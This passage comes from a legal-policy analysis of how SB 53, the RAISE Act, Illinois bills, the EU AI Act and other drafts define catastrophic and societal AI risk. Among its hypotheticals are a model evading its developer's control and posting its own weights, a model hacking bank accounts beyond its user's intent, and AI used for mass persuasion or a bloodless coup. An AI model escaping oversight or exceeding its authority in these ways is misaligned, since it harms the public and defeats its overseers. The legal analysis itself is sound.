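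The text of New York's bill that the State Senate received in 2025 already set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, and the version that the Senate and Assembly passed in June kept both figures. Exactly 100 deaths would have met New York's test ("one hundred or more") but not the one in California's July draft ("more than 100").

California's drafters then halved the required number of victims between July and September. The September analysis lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower number is not on that list, which makes sense because it broadens the definition. The July draft had counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. The drafters may have lowered the number in exchange for removing those words, since the change partly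 makes up for their loss. This is an inference from the two texts, and nobody gave it as a reason.

New York lowered its threshold to 50 victims because it adopted California's whole definition. MultiState reports that Governor Hochul threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's law, and that she and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed to replace much of it. The resulting amendment made the law cover smaller disasters but weakened it in other respects, including by cutting the maximum penalties by 90%.

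SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion property threshold for inflation. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, $1 billion in 2036 will buy what about $740 million buys in 2026. The property threshold will therefore become easier to reach each year, while the threshold for harm to people stays the same.

### What counts as property

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", which can include a patent as well as a power station, but it does not explain what property is. Section 655 of California's Civil Code lists things that a person can own, including inanimate objects, domestic animals, debts, an author's compositions, trademarks and the goodwill of a business. The list also covers money in a bank account, because that money is legally a debt the bank owes its customer.

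The July draft referred to "damage to rights in money or property", the phrase New York also used. The enacted law refers to "damage to, or loss of, property". Adding "loss" covers theft more clearly, since stolen money is lost rather than damaged. Dropping "rights in money" may exclude some financial harm that the draft would have covered, such as a broken contract for future payments.

A share is intangible property, and the July draft had no exception for a fall in its value. On 27 January 2025, for example, the AI chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. None of SB 53's pathways would apply to that event. But if an unsupervised model had broken into a large listed company and done $5 million of damage, a 1 per cent fall in the company's shares could have taken the total past the $1 billion threshold,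 with most of the loss coming from investors' reaction.

The September amendments removed this problem by adding the exception for lost equity value. The exception covers a fall in the value of shares, not the loss of the shares themselves. If a model tricked a broker into transferring $2 billion of shares to a thief, the owners would have lost their property, and the theft should count. The exception also applies only to equity. Suppose an autonomous cyberattack on an exchange cut the market value of a cryptocurrency by $5 billion. Holders could argue that the attack had damaged their intangible property, while the developer would say that every coin still existed and only its price had changed. The statute does not resolve this, but the exception for equity suggests that legislators thought a fall in price could otherwise count as damage.

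Destroyed data is easier to count as property damage under SB 53 than stolen data. In *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), the California Court of Appeal held that a crashed database was not a "direct physical loss" under an insurance policy. SB 53 avoids that result because it covers intangible property and does not require the loss to be physical.

Copying leaves the owner with the original, but it can still destroy a trade secret, which is valuable only while competitors do not know it. The most valuable trade secret involved may be the model itself. If a model evaded its developer's control and posted its own weights on a public website, the developer could lose an asset worth more than $1 billion, and the definition does not exclude the developer's own property. The records of 50 million hospital patients are less likely to qualify, because California law does not clearly treat patients'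 strong interest in keeping them private as ownership. If thieves used the records to empty the patients' bank accounts, the stolen money would count.

On an ordinary reading, SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage does not count lost income. Suppose a cyberattack closes a port for a week, repairs cost $50 million, and businesses that depend on the port lose $3 billion in sales. Only the $50 million would count, a twentieth of the threshold. California's negligence law treats lost sales of this kind separately from property damage. After the Aliso Canyon gas leak, the state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income in negligence when the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. That case did not interpret the word "property" in a safety statute, and a court could read SB 53 more broadly.

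In February 2024 criminals used ransomware to shut down Change Healthcare, a company that handles payments for much of the American health system. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, paid a $22 million ransom and estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year. Suppose an unsupervised frontier model had carried out the attack instead. The ransom would count toward the $1 billion threshold, because UnitedHealth lost the money. The cost of repairing and replacing systems probably would too. Lost business probably would not, and payments that reached hospitals late would not, because they were not lost. Whether the total exceeded $1 billion would depend on how a court classified the company's response costs.

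If patients died because a hospital could not treat them in time, their deaths would also count towards the 50, although it is often hard to prove that a particular patient would otherwise have lived. The hospital's inability to treat patients would not count by itself, however long it lasted.

### The value of a casualty

A risk can qualify through either casualties or property damage, so setting the thresholds at 50 people and $1 billion implicitly equates one casualty with $20 million of damage. Under the earlier threshold of 100 people, the equivalent was $10 million.

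Federal agencies have an official number to compare these with, the value of a statistical life, which they use to weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent. It is based on what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the US Department of Transportation used for 2024.

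At the official value of $13.7 million per death, 50 deaths come to $685 million, about 73 come to $1 billion, and 100 come to $1.37 billion. The enacted laws, which set the threshold at 50 deaths, therefore give deaths somewhat more weight relative to property damage than the official value does. The earlier drafts, which set it at 100, gave them somewhat less.

The state laws give a serious injury, which might include a broken leg, the same weight as a death. The Department of Transportation values a "serious" injury, the third of six levels on a medical scale, at 10.5 per cent of a death, or about $1.4 million. Fifty-one such injuries come to roughly $73 million. An incident with that many injured people and no deaths would meet the threshold, while a fire that destroyed $900 million of property would not.

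The arithmetic does not prove that the legislators chose badly, but it makes the figures harder to defend as precise. Fifty, 100 and $1 billion are round numbers, and they look more like a political judgment about what counts as "catastrophic" than the result of a calculation. A preference for 50 over 100, or the reverse, needs some reason other than the value of a statistical life, which equates $1 billion with a number of lives between the two.

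### The cliff at 50

With a threshold, the legal treatment changes abruptly between 50 casualties and 51. The threshold also depends only on the number of people, and doesn't directly account for probability. One common measure of risk, the expected number of deaths, includes both by multiplying the chance of an event by the number of people it would kill.

| Risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Above the threshold? |
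|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40 | 0.4 | No |
| B | 0.01% | 200 | 0.02 | Yes |

Risk A would cause 20 times as many expected deaths as risk B, but only risk B can qualify as a catastrophic risk. (The law also requires a risk to be "material", and a developer might argue that a chance of 1 in 10,000 is not.) A company that cared only about compliance would study risk B and could ignore risk A.

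The number of deaths from a real risk is rarely fixed, which makes the cutoff at the threshold less sharp. Suppose a model creates a 1 per cent chance of an attack. If the attack happens, there is an 80 per cent chance that it kills 20 people and a 20 per cent chance that it kills 120. The average attack kills 40 people, as in risk A, but there is now a 0.2 per cent chance of 120 deaths, which is above the threshold. A developer that compared only the average with the threshold would wrongly leave this risk out, so it has to estimate the chance of more than 50 casualties.

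For weapons, the exact threshold will often make little difference to what a developer tests. An evaluation can show whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent, but not whether the novice would then kill 40 people or 60, because that depends on the place, the weather and how quickly ambulances arrive. Any developer that takes the risk from weapons seriously will have to test for the capability anyway. The threshold matters more for cyberattacks and theft, where losses of $10 million or $100 million are much more common than losses of $1 billion and a developer could plausibly argue that its model would cause only the smaller ones.

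Legislators could have avoided a sharp cutoff by using expected harm as the test. But they would then have needed probabilities for events that have never happened, and two honest developers' estimates could differ by a factor of 100. Large disasters may also deserve extra weight, because a hospital that can treat 10 poisoned patients well may lose a much larger share of its patients if 200 arrive at once. This supports a gradual increase in concern as the numbers rise, but it does not explain why duties should start at 51 people. The best defence of the cutoff is that a developer can understand it in advance and an attorney general can apply it afterwards.

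### Definitions that do not count victims

Two other Illinois bills from the session that produced SB 315 cover a harm that one person can suffer as well as the usual catastrophic risk. SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, adds a "child safety risk". Didech's House bill of the same name, HB 4705, proposes the same definition.

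The risk covers chatbot behaviour in conversation with someone under 18 that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing the child's death or bodily injury, including through self-harm. It also covers damage to mental health that amounts to "severe emotional distress". Illinois courts already use that phrase in lawsuits over outrageous conduct to mean distress so intense that no reasonable person could be expected to endure it.

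If a chatbot encouraged a 15-year-old to cut herself, SB 53 would not apply, because there is only one victim and the harm fits none of the law's pathways. The Illinois bills would require the company to assess, reduce and publicly describe the risk of such a conversation.

The bills limit the duty in other ways. The risk must be material and foreseeable, the chatbot must have at least a million monthly users, and children must be likely to use it. The requirement of intent or recklessness excludes a clumsy answer that happens to upset someone, but it also means a court must decide what a reckless person would have said in the chatbot's place.

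The reporting requirement again leaves out mental harm, because a "child safety incident" requires death or bodily injury. If the chatbot caused the 15-year-old months of severe distress but she did not hurt herself, the company would have had to assess that risk in advance but would not have to report the harm. This may be because a company can learn of a death or an injury more easily than of a user's state of mind.

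The wording also leaves a gap between who has duties and which risks are covered. The duties fall on any large chatbot provider, which can be a company with as little as $25 million in revenue. But the definition of the risk covers only a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. Under a literal reading, a company that rents its model from someone else would have to publish a plan for a risk that its own chatbot cannot pose. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended that, since many companion chatbots run on rented models.

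The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published two model bills for state legislatures that take opposite approaches to counting victims. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis) sets no minimum number. It would treat a frontier model as a product, so that one injured person could sue its developer as the manufacturer under the state's existing product liability law.

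That bill mentions severe psychological harm twice. A model counts as a frontier model if, without meaningful human control, it could cause death, substantial physical injury or illness, severe psychological harm, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill also requires courts deciding whether a model was defective to consider whether the developer tested for those harms and for large-scale property damage. A developer that never checked whether its model could push a vulnerable user into a breakdown would be in a weaker position in court. Under the bill, existing state law would determine whether that user could recover damages for the breakdown alone.

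The other model bill, which Tsalidis, in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, drafted for disasters, does count victims and leaves psychological harm out. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means that victims would not have to prove that the developer was at fault. Any of four outcomes would qualify:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
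- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Under the bill, deaths, injuries and property damage can each accumulate over 12 months. Unlike the state laws, the bill sets separate thresholds for deaths and injuries. Dividing $1 billion by each threshold implies a value of $10 million for a death and $2 million for an injury, which is much closer to the Department of Transportation's ratio than the state laws' equal treatment of the two. The thresholds do not combine, so 90 deaths and 450 injuries would not qualify on those grounds. In the hospital example, a significant shutdown would qualify under the infrastructure clause, without anyone having to work out which of the hospital's losses were losses of property.

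### The objection that a body count prices lives

Some people will find any such threshold offensive. It appears to imply that the loss suffered by the families of 50 dead people was not catastrophic, and it places those deaths on the same scale as property damage and financial losses.

The usual reply is that the number only determines which risks trigger special duties and does not permit anyone to cause the deaths of 50 people. A clause in SB 53 adds its duties to those under other laws without relieving anyone of them, and New York's law has a similar clause. A developer whose carelessness killed one person could still face a claim for wrongful death. The law also does not let a company offset deaths against property damage, for instance by accepting 10 more deaths because it had prevented $200 million of damage. Speed limits and building codes also set thresholds within a continuous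 range of danger, and few people think a 30 mph limit means that deaths at 29 mph are acceptable.

This reply is right about what the threshold means in law, but the number still matters in cases that fall below it. For example, SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers safety staff who disclose either a breach of the act's transparency rules or a danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. An employee who warned the attorney general that a model could help someone kill 40 people would not be describing a catastrophic risk, and would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

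The reply is weaker when a law's threshold affects compensation, and not just which dangers a company has to study. Under the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, the families of 100 victims could recover damages without proving fault. If 99 people had died and none of the other three outcomes had occurred, their families could still sue, but they would have to prove negligence or a defect in the model against a company that holds most of the evidence.

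## Harm to society as a whole

Counting only casualties and property losses leaves out damage to the things a society depends on, such as fair elections, working courts and a reliable supply of money. The EU's definition of systemic risk and a few bills cover some of that damage. The American state laws cover it only if it also kills or injures enough people, or destroys enough property, through one of their three pathways.

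### What societal destabilisation means

Societal destabilisation is harm to the institutions, order or trust on which a society runs. Economists have a similar idea in finance, called systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes a standard definition by Kaufman and Scott, which describes it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in its individual parts.

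Whether a harm affects society as a whole does not depend on the number of victims. If a contaminated medicine killed 300 patients, their families could still turn to working hospitals, courts and regulators. If someone secretly altered the count in a national election, nobody would be injured, but the country would have lost its means of choosing a government. Some events do both kinds of harm, such as an epidemic that kills thousands of people and overwhelms the hospitals.

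Economic loss is also different from harm to society as a whole. A fraud that costs investors $2 billion makes them poorer but barely changes anyone else's life. A fault that stopped all card payments and wages for a week might destroy almost no property, but it would leave many people unable to buy food.

Ordinary political change is the hardest to distinguish from destabilisation. Voters throw out governments, protest movements change laws, and new parties abolish old institutions, and the losing side often calls this destabilising. One workable test is to treat a change as ordinary politics if people bring it about lawfully and can undo it at the next election, and as destabilisation if it disables the means of choosing or removing a government. The test does not settle every case, because a model might persuade people lawfully but on a scale that no human campaign could match.

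### Similar wording in existing laws

None of the enacted frontier AI laws in the United States or the EU uses the phrase "societal destabilisation". The EU AI Act comes closest, with "society as a whole".

China directly regulates AI's influence over society, though its rules cover public AI services in general, not only frontier models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the Interim Measures of August 2023, which apply to generative AI with "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities". Providers must register such models and pass a security assessment before release, and one condition is that the models uphold core socialist values. China's AI Safety Governance Framework includes a category for societal risks but is not binding. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the country's current rules mainly address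 harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to manage the risks of models above a computing threshold. Its definition of "high-impact" AI refers to life, physical safety and fundamental rights, but not to society as a whole. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025, defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss to an individual, so it would not have covered harms with no individual victim.

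Australia and the United Kingdom have no frontier AI statute, but both have older laws with relevant wording. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 refers to the country's "social or economic stability". The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 more concretely defines an emergency partly by disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, and to communications, transport and health services. A legislature that wanted to protect society from AI could start from that list.

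### The EU definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. The market impact must come from the models' reach or from harm to one of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and "society as a whole". The harm may have happened already or be "reasonably foreseeable". The definition does not set a minimum number of victims or amount of loss.

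Harms to public health and safety overlap with the deaths and injuries that the American laws cover. In *Tsakouridis* (2010), a case about deporting a convicted drug dealer, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted public security broadly, holding that it can include the functioning of institutions and essential public services. If the court gives the phrase the same meaning in the AI Act, much societal destabilisation would already count as a threat to public security.

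Fundamental rights belong to individuals, so a breach usually has a victim. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive listed these rights alongside life, physical integrity and property as interests that a duty of care protects. SB 53 has no equivalent provision. If employers used a model that wrongly marked down a million women's job applications, the model would interfere with a fundamental right without causing any injury or property damage covered by SB 53.

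The Act does not define "society as a whole", but its recitals give examples. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Courts use them to interpret a law, but they do not create duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also mentions a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Harm to one city could therefore qualify if it met the rest of the definition. Recital 5, in the text published by the Council of the EU, lists "societal" harm separately from physical, psychological and economic harm.

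"Reasonably foreseeable" covers harms that have not happened yet. The test is what a provider (the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) could reasonably have foreseen, even if it never thought about the risk. Article 3 uses the same words for misuse, which includes any use that may result from predictable human behaviour, so a provider could hardly argue that it never expected propagandists to try its model.

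The value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through the businesses that build products on it, to the people who use those products. If 400 companies build search tools, phone assistants and news apps on a model that misstates voting rules, the flaw reaches the public through all 400. The model's provider has to consider this even though other companies built the products. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) sees a gap here, because the companies that build the products have far fewer duties unless their use of the model falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories.

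The reference to the Union market makes it unclear whether the definition covers harm to democracy. On a narrow reading, a provider could ignore a threat to an election unless it also had economic effects. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the market includes the legal order that makes it work, and fundamental rights are part of that order. They admit the wording does not settle the matter and recommend deleting the phrase. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has the same legal basis in the EU treaties but does not require an effect on the market.

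### Risks "specific" to the most advanced models

The phrase that could exclude the most is "specific to the high-impact capabilities". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read the requirement:

- The type of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude nearly everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
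- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if ordinary models share them. This would include almost any harm from generated text or images.

The paper favors the widest reading but concludes that the reading that compares risk levels fits the Act best. That reading matches Article 3(2), which defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and Recital 110, under which systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, in a copy hosted by PPC Land (2025), also describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models.

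This reading can exclude a serious risk because it is already widespread. Suppose an older model would let a fraudster deceive 100,000 voters about where to vote, and the newest model would let him deceive 105,000. The newest model adds little to an already large harm, so the risk is probably not systemic.

False statements by chatbots raise the same problem. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which the rate of false statements was 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for its more capable successor, GPT-4. If the rate falls as models improve, false statements are not specific to the best models. A provider might still have to consider them because people are more likely to believe a falsehood that is fluent and well presented, but Hacker and colleagues call this a narrow basis for including them. They find a better case for including large-scale discrimination, because more people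 use the most advanced models, and for more purposes, although the evidence on whether bigger models are more biased is mixed.

A model can also drop out of the most advanced group when rivals overtake it, even though people still use it in the same way and it poses the same risk to them.

### The definition and the capability test

Scholars disagree about whether this definition decides which models have to meet the EU's systemic-risk duties. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the text as amended up to July 2026, seems to leave it out. A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and neither condition mentions harm to society. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

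Kierans and colleagues read the article this way, so they treat a model as having systemic risk if it passes the capability test or the Commission designates it. Carey also treats capability and computing power as decisive, but objects that a model below the threshold could be dangerous if someone connected it to critical infrastructure, while a model above it might pose no systemic risk. Recital 112, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, partly supports their reading. It states that a model meeting the threshold for high-impact capabilities should be "presumed" to have systemic risk.

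Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and meet the definition in Article 3(65) to count as a systemic risk. They reason that if capabilities alone were enough, every frontier model would count, including one with near-perfect safeguards that could not cause the harms in that definition.

Article 52 partly supports this argument. It lets a provider argue that its model passes the capability test but, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. That exception would be pointless if capability alone settled the question. But the provider has to justify the exception, and the Commission can reject its arguments. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, adds that the provider bears the burden of rebutting the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The better view is therefore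 that the capability test decides which models are covered by default, and the definition allows a narrow exception. The definition has more influence on which risks a provider must assess once its model is covered.

A dangerous model can also fall outside the rules because it isn't general enough. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, meets or exceeds many of the criteria that the Act associates with systemic risk, which include lowering the barriers to developing biological weapons. However, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act, and the text is ambiguous about whether a protein model performs a wide enough range of tasks to qualify.

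### Two bills with other societal harms

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the UK Parliament, would protect the state's ability to govern. It would ban any AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The ban would also apply to the state. The list of protected authorities does not include Parliament or the courts.

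The draft would also require the government to set precautions that developers must take against improving certain skills in their models. One is "human manipulation capability". A system has it if it can persuade or deceive people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious physical, material or clinically recognised psychological harm, or into actions materially contrary to public safety, public health or national security. The system must be able to do this with little or no human direction and without being materially limited by the kind of action.

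An exception covers any expression, opinion or other conduct by the persuaded people that is protected by the right to freedom of expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. If a chatbot persuaded 10,000 people to publish angry articles about the government, the articles would normally fall within the exception, but burning down telephone masts at its urging would not.

The exception covers what people do after the system has persuaded them, but does not directly protect what the system tells them. It also leaves a gap for voting, which European human rights law protects mainly through a separate article on free elections that the draft does not mention. A minister could claim that voting for a party that wanted to abolish the army was contrary to national security. A court would probably reject that claim, but the drafters could prevent it by adding voting to the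 exception.

The social and economic part of the definition of "adverse AI incident" in the U.S. Senate's Hawley-Blumenthal bill joins "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" with "and", so a literal reader would require damage to all three at once. The drafters probably meant "or", since the bill later directs the Secretary of Energy to evaluate threats to economic competition and to civil liberties as separate items. The word "incident" also fits poorly because it suggests an event, while the erosion of these things is usually gradual.

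### Four cases

| Case | The three US state laws | EU systemic risk | ControlAI's draft | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion before an election | No | Probably | Usually not | If a foreign adversary is behind it |
| Run on banks | Only through a listed pathway | Probably | Possibly | Probably |
| Rapid job loss | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Only with enough casualties or damage, through a listed pathway | Partly | Yes, if the system is powerful enough | Probably |

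*Mass persuasion before an election.* Suppose a campaign uses a frontier model to hold private conversations with five million voters in the week before a vote, telling each of them whatever is most likely to change their mind, true or false. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act mentions democratic processes, and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, lists harmful manipulation among its specified risks. The provider would still have to ask whether its newest model is significantly more persuasive than older ones. If the campaign used a very large online platform, one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the Digital Services Act would also require the platform to assess the risk to elections, whether or not the technology was among the most advanced.

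ControlAI's draft would not usually apply to a campaign to influence voters, because voting for a candidate is not an action that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers the risk that a foreign adversary will weaponise an AI system, so it could apply to such a campaign if a foreign government ran it, but probably not if a domestic party did.

On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and regulators closed it the next day. If an AI system caused a similar panic at a healthy bank by sending customers convincing false reports that the bank was about to fail, losses could easily exceed SB 53's $1 billion threshold, even without counting the fall in the bank's share price. But spreading a rumour is neither a cyberattack nor one of the crimes the law lists, so the law's definition would cover it only if the model had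 also evaded its developer's or user's control.

EU law defines systemic risk in finance as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The classic example is a bank run. A bank run fits the AI Act's definition of systemic risk less well, because panic spreads from bank to bank rather than along the AI value chain. It would fit better if thousands of companies let assistants built on the same model manage their cash, and the assistants all withdrew it at once. If the assistants ran on several companies' models, each provider could argue that its model alone would not have caused the run. Hacker and colleagues treat such correlated failures as a separate kind of systemic risk, which a definition based on single models can miss.

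The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would probably cover the panic as a threat to critical infrastructure, which in American law can include financial systems. Under ControlAI's draft, coverage would depend on whether a reasonable person would foresee that the withdrawals would cause serious material harm to others. One withdrawal is harmless, but the draft covers persuading groups.

Suppose employers replace a tenth of a country's workers with AI systems within a year. California's SB 53 would not apply, because lost wages are not damage to property and there is no single incident. It is less clear whether the job losses would be a systemic risk under the EU AI Act. They would have a large effect on the EU market, and more capable models could replace more people. However, Recital 110 does not mention employment, the replacements would result from many lawful business decisions, and a definition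 that covered any job loss would also cover any labour-saving tool.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin 2025) treats mass unemployment from automation as a first-order effect, and the political instability or breakdown that may follow as a second-order effect. The second-order effect is much closer to societal destabilisation, but mass unemployment does not automatically lead to it. American unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent to nearly 15 per cent between February and April 2020, and the country's institutions kept working, partly because the government sent people money. A provider can estimate which tasks its model can do, but not how a future government will respond. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition is the most promising of the four because it names labour markets, though the problems with "and" and "incident" still apply.

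*Seizure of power.* Suppose a dozen officials use an AI system to forge military orders, monitor their opponents and run ministries without the civil servants who would have refused to help. They take control of the country in a weekend without killing anyone. This would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because it reaches neither threshold. If 60 people died, it would still qualify only if it involved one of the pathways listed in the law.

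The officials' actions would threaten public security and fundamental rights, two of the interests in the EU definition. The propagation requirement is harder to meet, because the plotters need only one copy of the model and no chain of businesses. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. ControlAI's draft fits best, since it concerns systems that can displace the army and police. It would ban the system for its capabilities, regardless of who instructed it. But a model that greatly helped the plotters without being able to disable the authorities might not meet the definition. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could treat the plotters as an "adversary" of the US government who had weaponised the system, though that term would fit poorly if the President led the plot.

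### The argument for including societal harm

Some of the largest harms involve no single event and no countable victims. In an election with 10 million voters and a margin of one percentage point, a model that switched just over 50,000 votes would reverse the result. None of those voters would have an injury to report, and no single conversation would have decided the election. A law that defines harm only as casualties and property damage would not cover this.

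Hacker and colleagues make a related argument about harms that are greater than the sum of their parts. If a chatbot wrongly accuses one man of a crime, he is seriously wronged, but society as a whole is not harmed. If people meet plausible falsehoods so often that they stop trusting news reports and evidence in court, everyone is worse off, including those who were never deceived. They add that such damage may be hard to reverse, since a company can correct a false statement but can't restore trust by updating its software.

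Protecting institutions also protects people from other harms. Someone injured by a defective product relies on a court to award compensation, and a city hit by a chemical attack relies on its emergency services. When those institutions fail, harms that a society could normally contain become much worse.

Supporters of the American definition can reply that it covers the dangers most likely to cause such a failure, because an attack on a power grid or a deliberate epidemic would also kill people. This is true of violent destabilisation, but not of a stolen election or a bloodless coup. Supporters could also argue that these dangers should be left to election law, banking regulation and the criminal law on treason. But those laws mostly apply to people who misuse a model, and do not require its developer to look for the danger before releasing it.

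### Vagueness, free speech and measurement

Critics object that "harm to society" has no clear meaning. Carey argues that the EU definition turns uncertainty about AI into an open-ended legal category and lets the companies that build the models decide much of what it covers. Those companies are likely to favour risks they can quantify, so the vaguest interests may get the least attention. Hacker and colleagues report other scholars' constitutional concern that vague terms give officials political discretion without a clear democratic mandate.

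Lawmakers can address much of this by naming specific functions instead of "society". A definition could refer to a national payment system that stops for more than a day, or to an election that officials cannot complete. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act already uses similar wording. Such a definition would cover the run on banks if payments stopped, but it would not easily cover mass persuasion, because every polling station might still open on time and count its votes correctly.

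The free speech objection is strongest against limits on political persuasion, which is central to what free speech protects. A developer that had to limit it might make its model refuse to discuss politics. US courts could block even a duty to publish an assessment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as disinformation and extremism. A state that required AI developers to report on "destabilising" speech could expect a similar challenge.

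A government could also use such a law against its opponents. China's rules on "social mobilization capabilities" apply alongside a requirement to uphold the state's values, and officials could easily use them against peaceful dissent. ControlAI's exception for protected expression partly addresses this risk. It would be better to regulate particular methods, such as impersonating election officials, giving false polling dates or running thousands of fake accounts, because these rules do not depend on which political views a message supports. They would not cover a model that persuaded millions of people honestly and openly, but a democracy probably should not treat that as a harm to be prevented by law, even if the scale is uncomfortable.

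The last objection is that there is no agreed way to measure risk. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines give a specific method for calculating it. Two providers could study the same danger to an election and reach opposite conclusions, and a regulator would have no accepted way to tell which was right.

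Officials can estimate the size of a societal harm by proxy, such as the hours a payment system was down or the number of voters who received a false polling date. The AI Act uses geography in its definition of a "widespread infringement", one version of which requires harm to people's collective interests in at least three member states. The cause of a harm is harder to establish than its size. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The court had no figure for how many votes the campaign had changed. A developer cannot be expected to predict such a figure before releasing a model if a court cannot obtain it after an election.

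This is a good reason not to make large penalties depend on whether a model destabilised society, but it is a weaker objection to a duty to investigate. A developer can test how well its model impersonates an official, or how often it agrees to write false voting instructions, without knowing whether this behaviour would change an election.

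## Causes, pathways and exclusions

Under SB 53, a threat to more than 50 lives counts as a catastrophic risk only if the harm comes about through one of three pathways, the developer's work materially contributes to it, and no exclusion applies. The statute requires both a harm threshold and a pathway, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the pathways as alternatives to the thresholds. On that reading, a model that briefly escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody would pose a catastrophic risk.

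### Help with weapons

SB 53's weapons pathway applies when a model gives "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon. It narrowly covers a model that reads a novice's notes on a failed nerve agent synthesis and identifies the step that went wrong, as a trained chemist could. Equally skilled help with a truck bomb falls just outside the pathway because the law does not list conventional explosives. The truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 was made mainly of fertiliser and fuel, but it killed by blast rather than poison. Help with stealing one of the listed weapons from an army depot may not be covered either, since the thieves neither create the weapon nor, at that stage, release it.

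SB 53 does not define "expert-level". The term describes the assistance, not the person receiving it, so a model that tells a professional virologist what a colleague could have told her still provides expert-level assistance. That assistance may contribute little to an attack, but the law addresses the size of the contribution under a separate requirement.

The June 2024 text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), instead covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to such a model. To apply that test, a developer has to estimate what attackers could do without the model. Under SB 53, a developer can start by comparing the model's answers with a specialist's.

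### Unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes

The second pathway covers a model that carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The July 2025 draft was wider. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", or commit certain crimes with "limited human intervention".

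van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe three cases that show how much the final wording leaves out:

- A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Nobody supervised the hacking, so the case is inside the pathway.
- A criminal uses a model to develop a computer worm that damages other people's property. He directed the work, so the case is outside.
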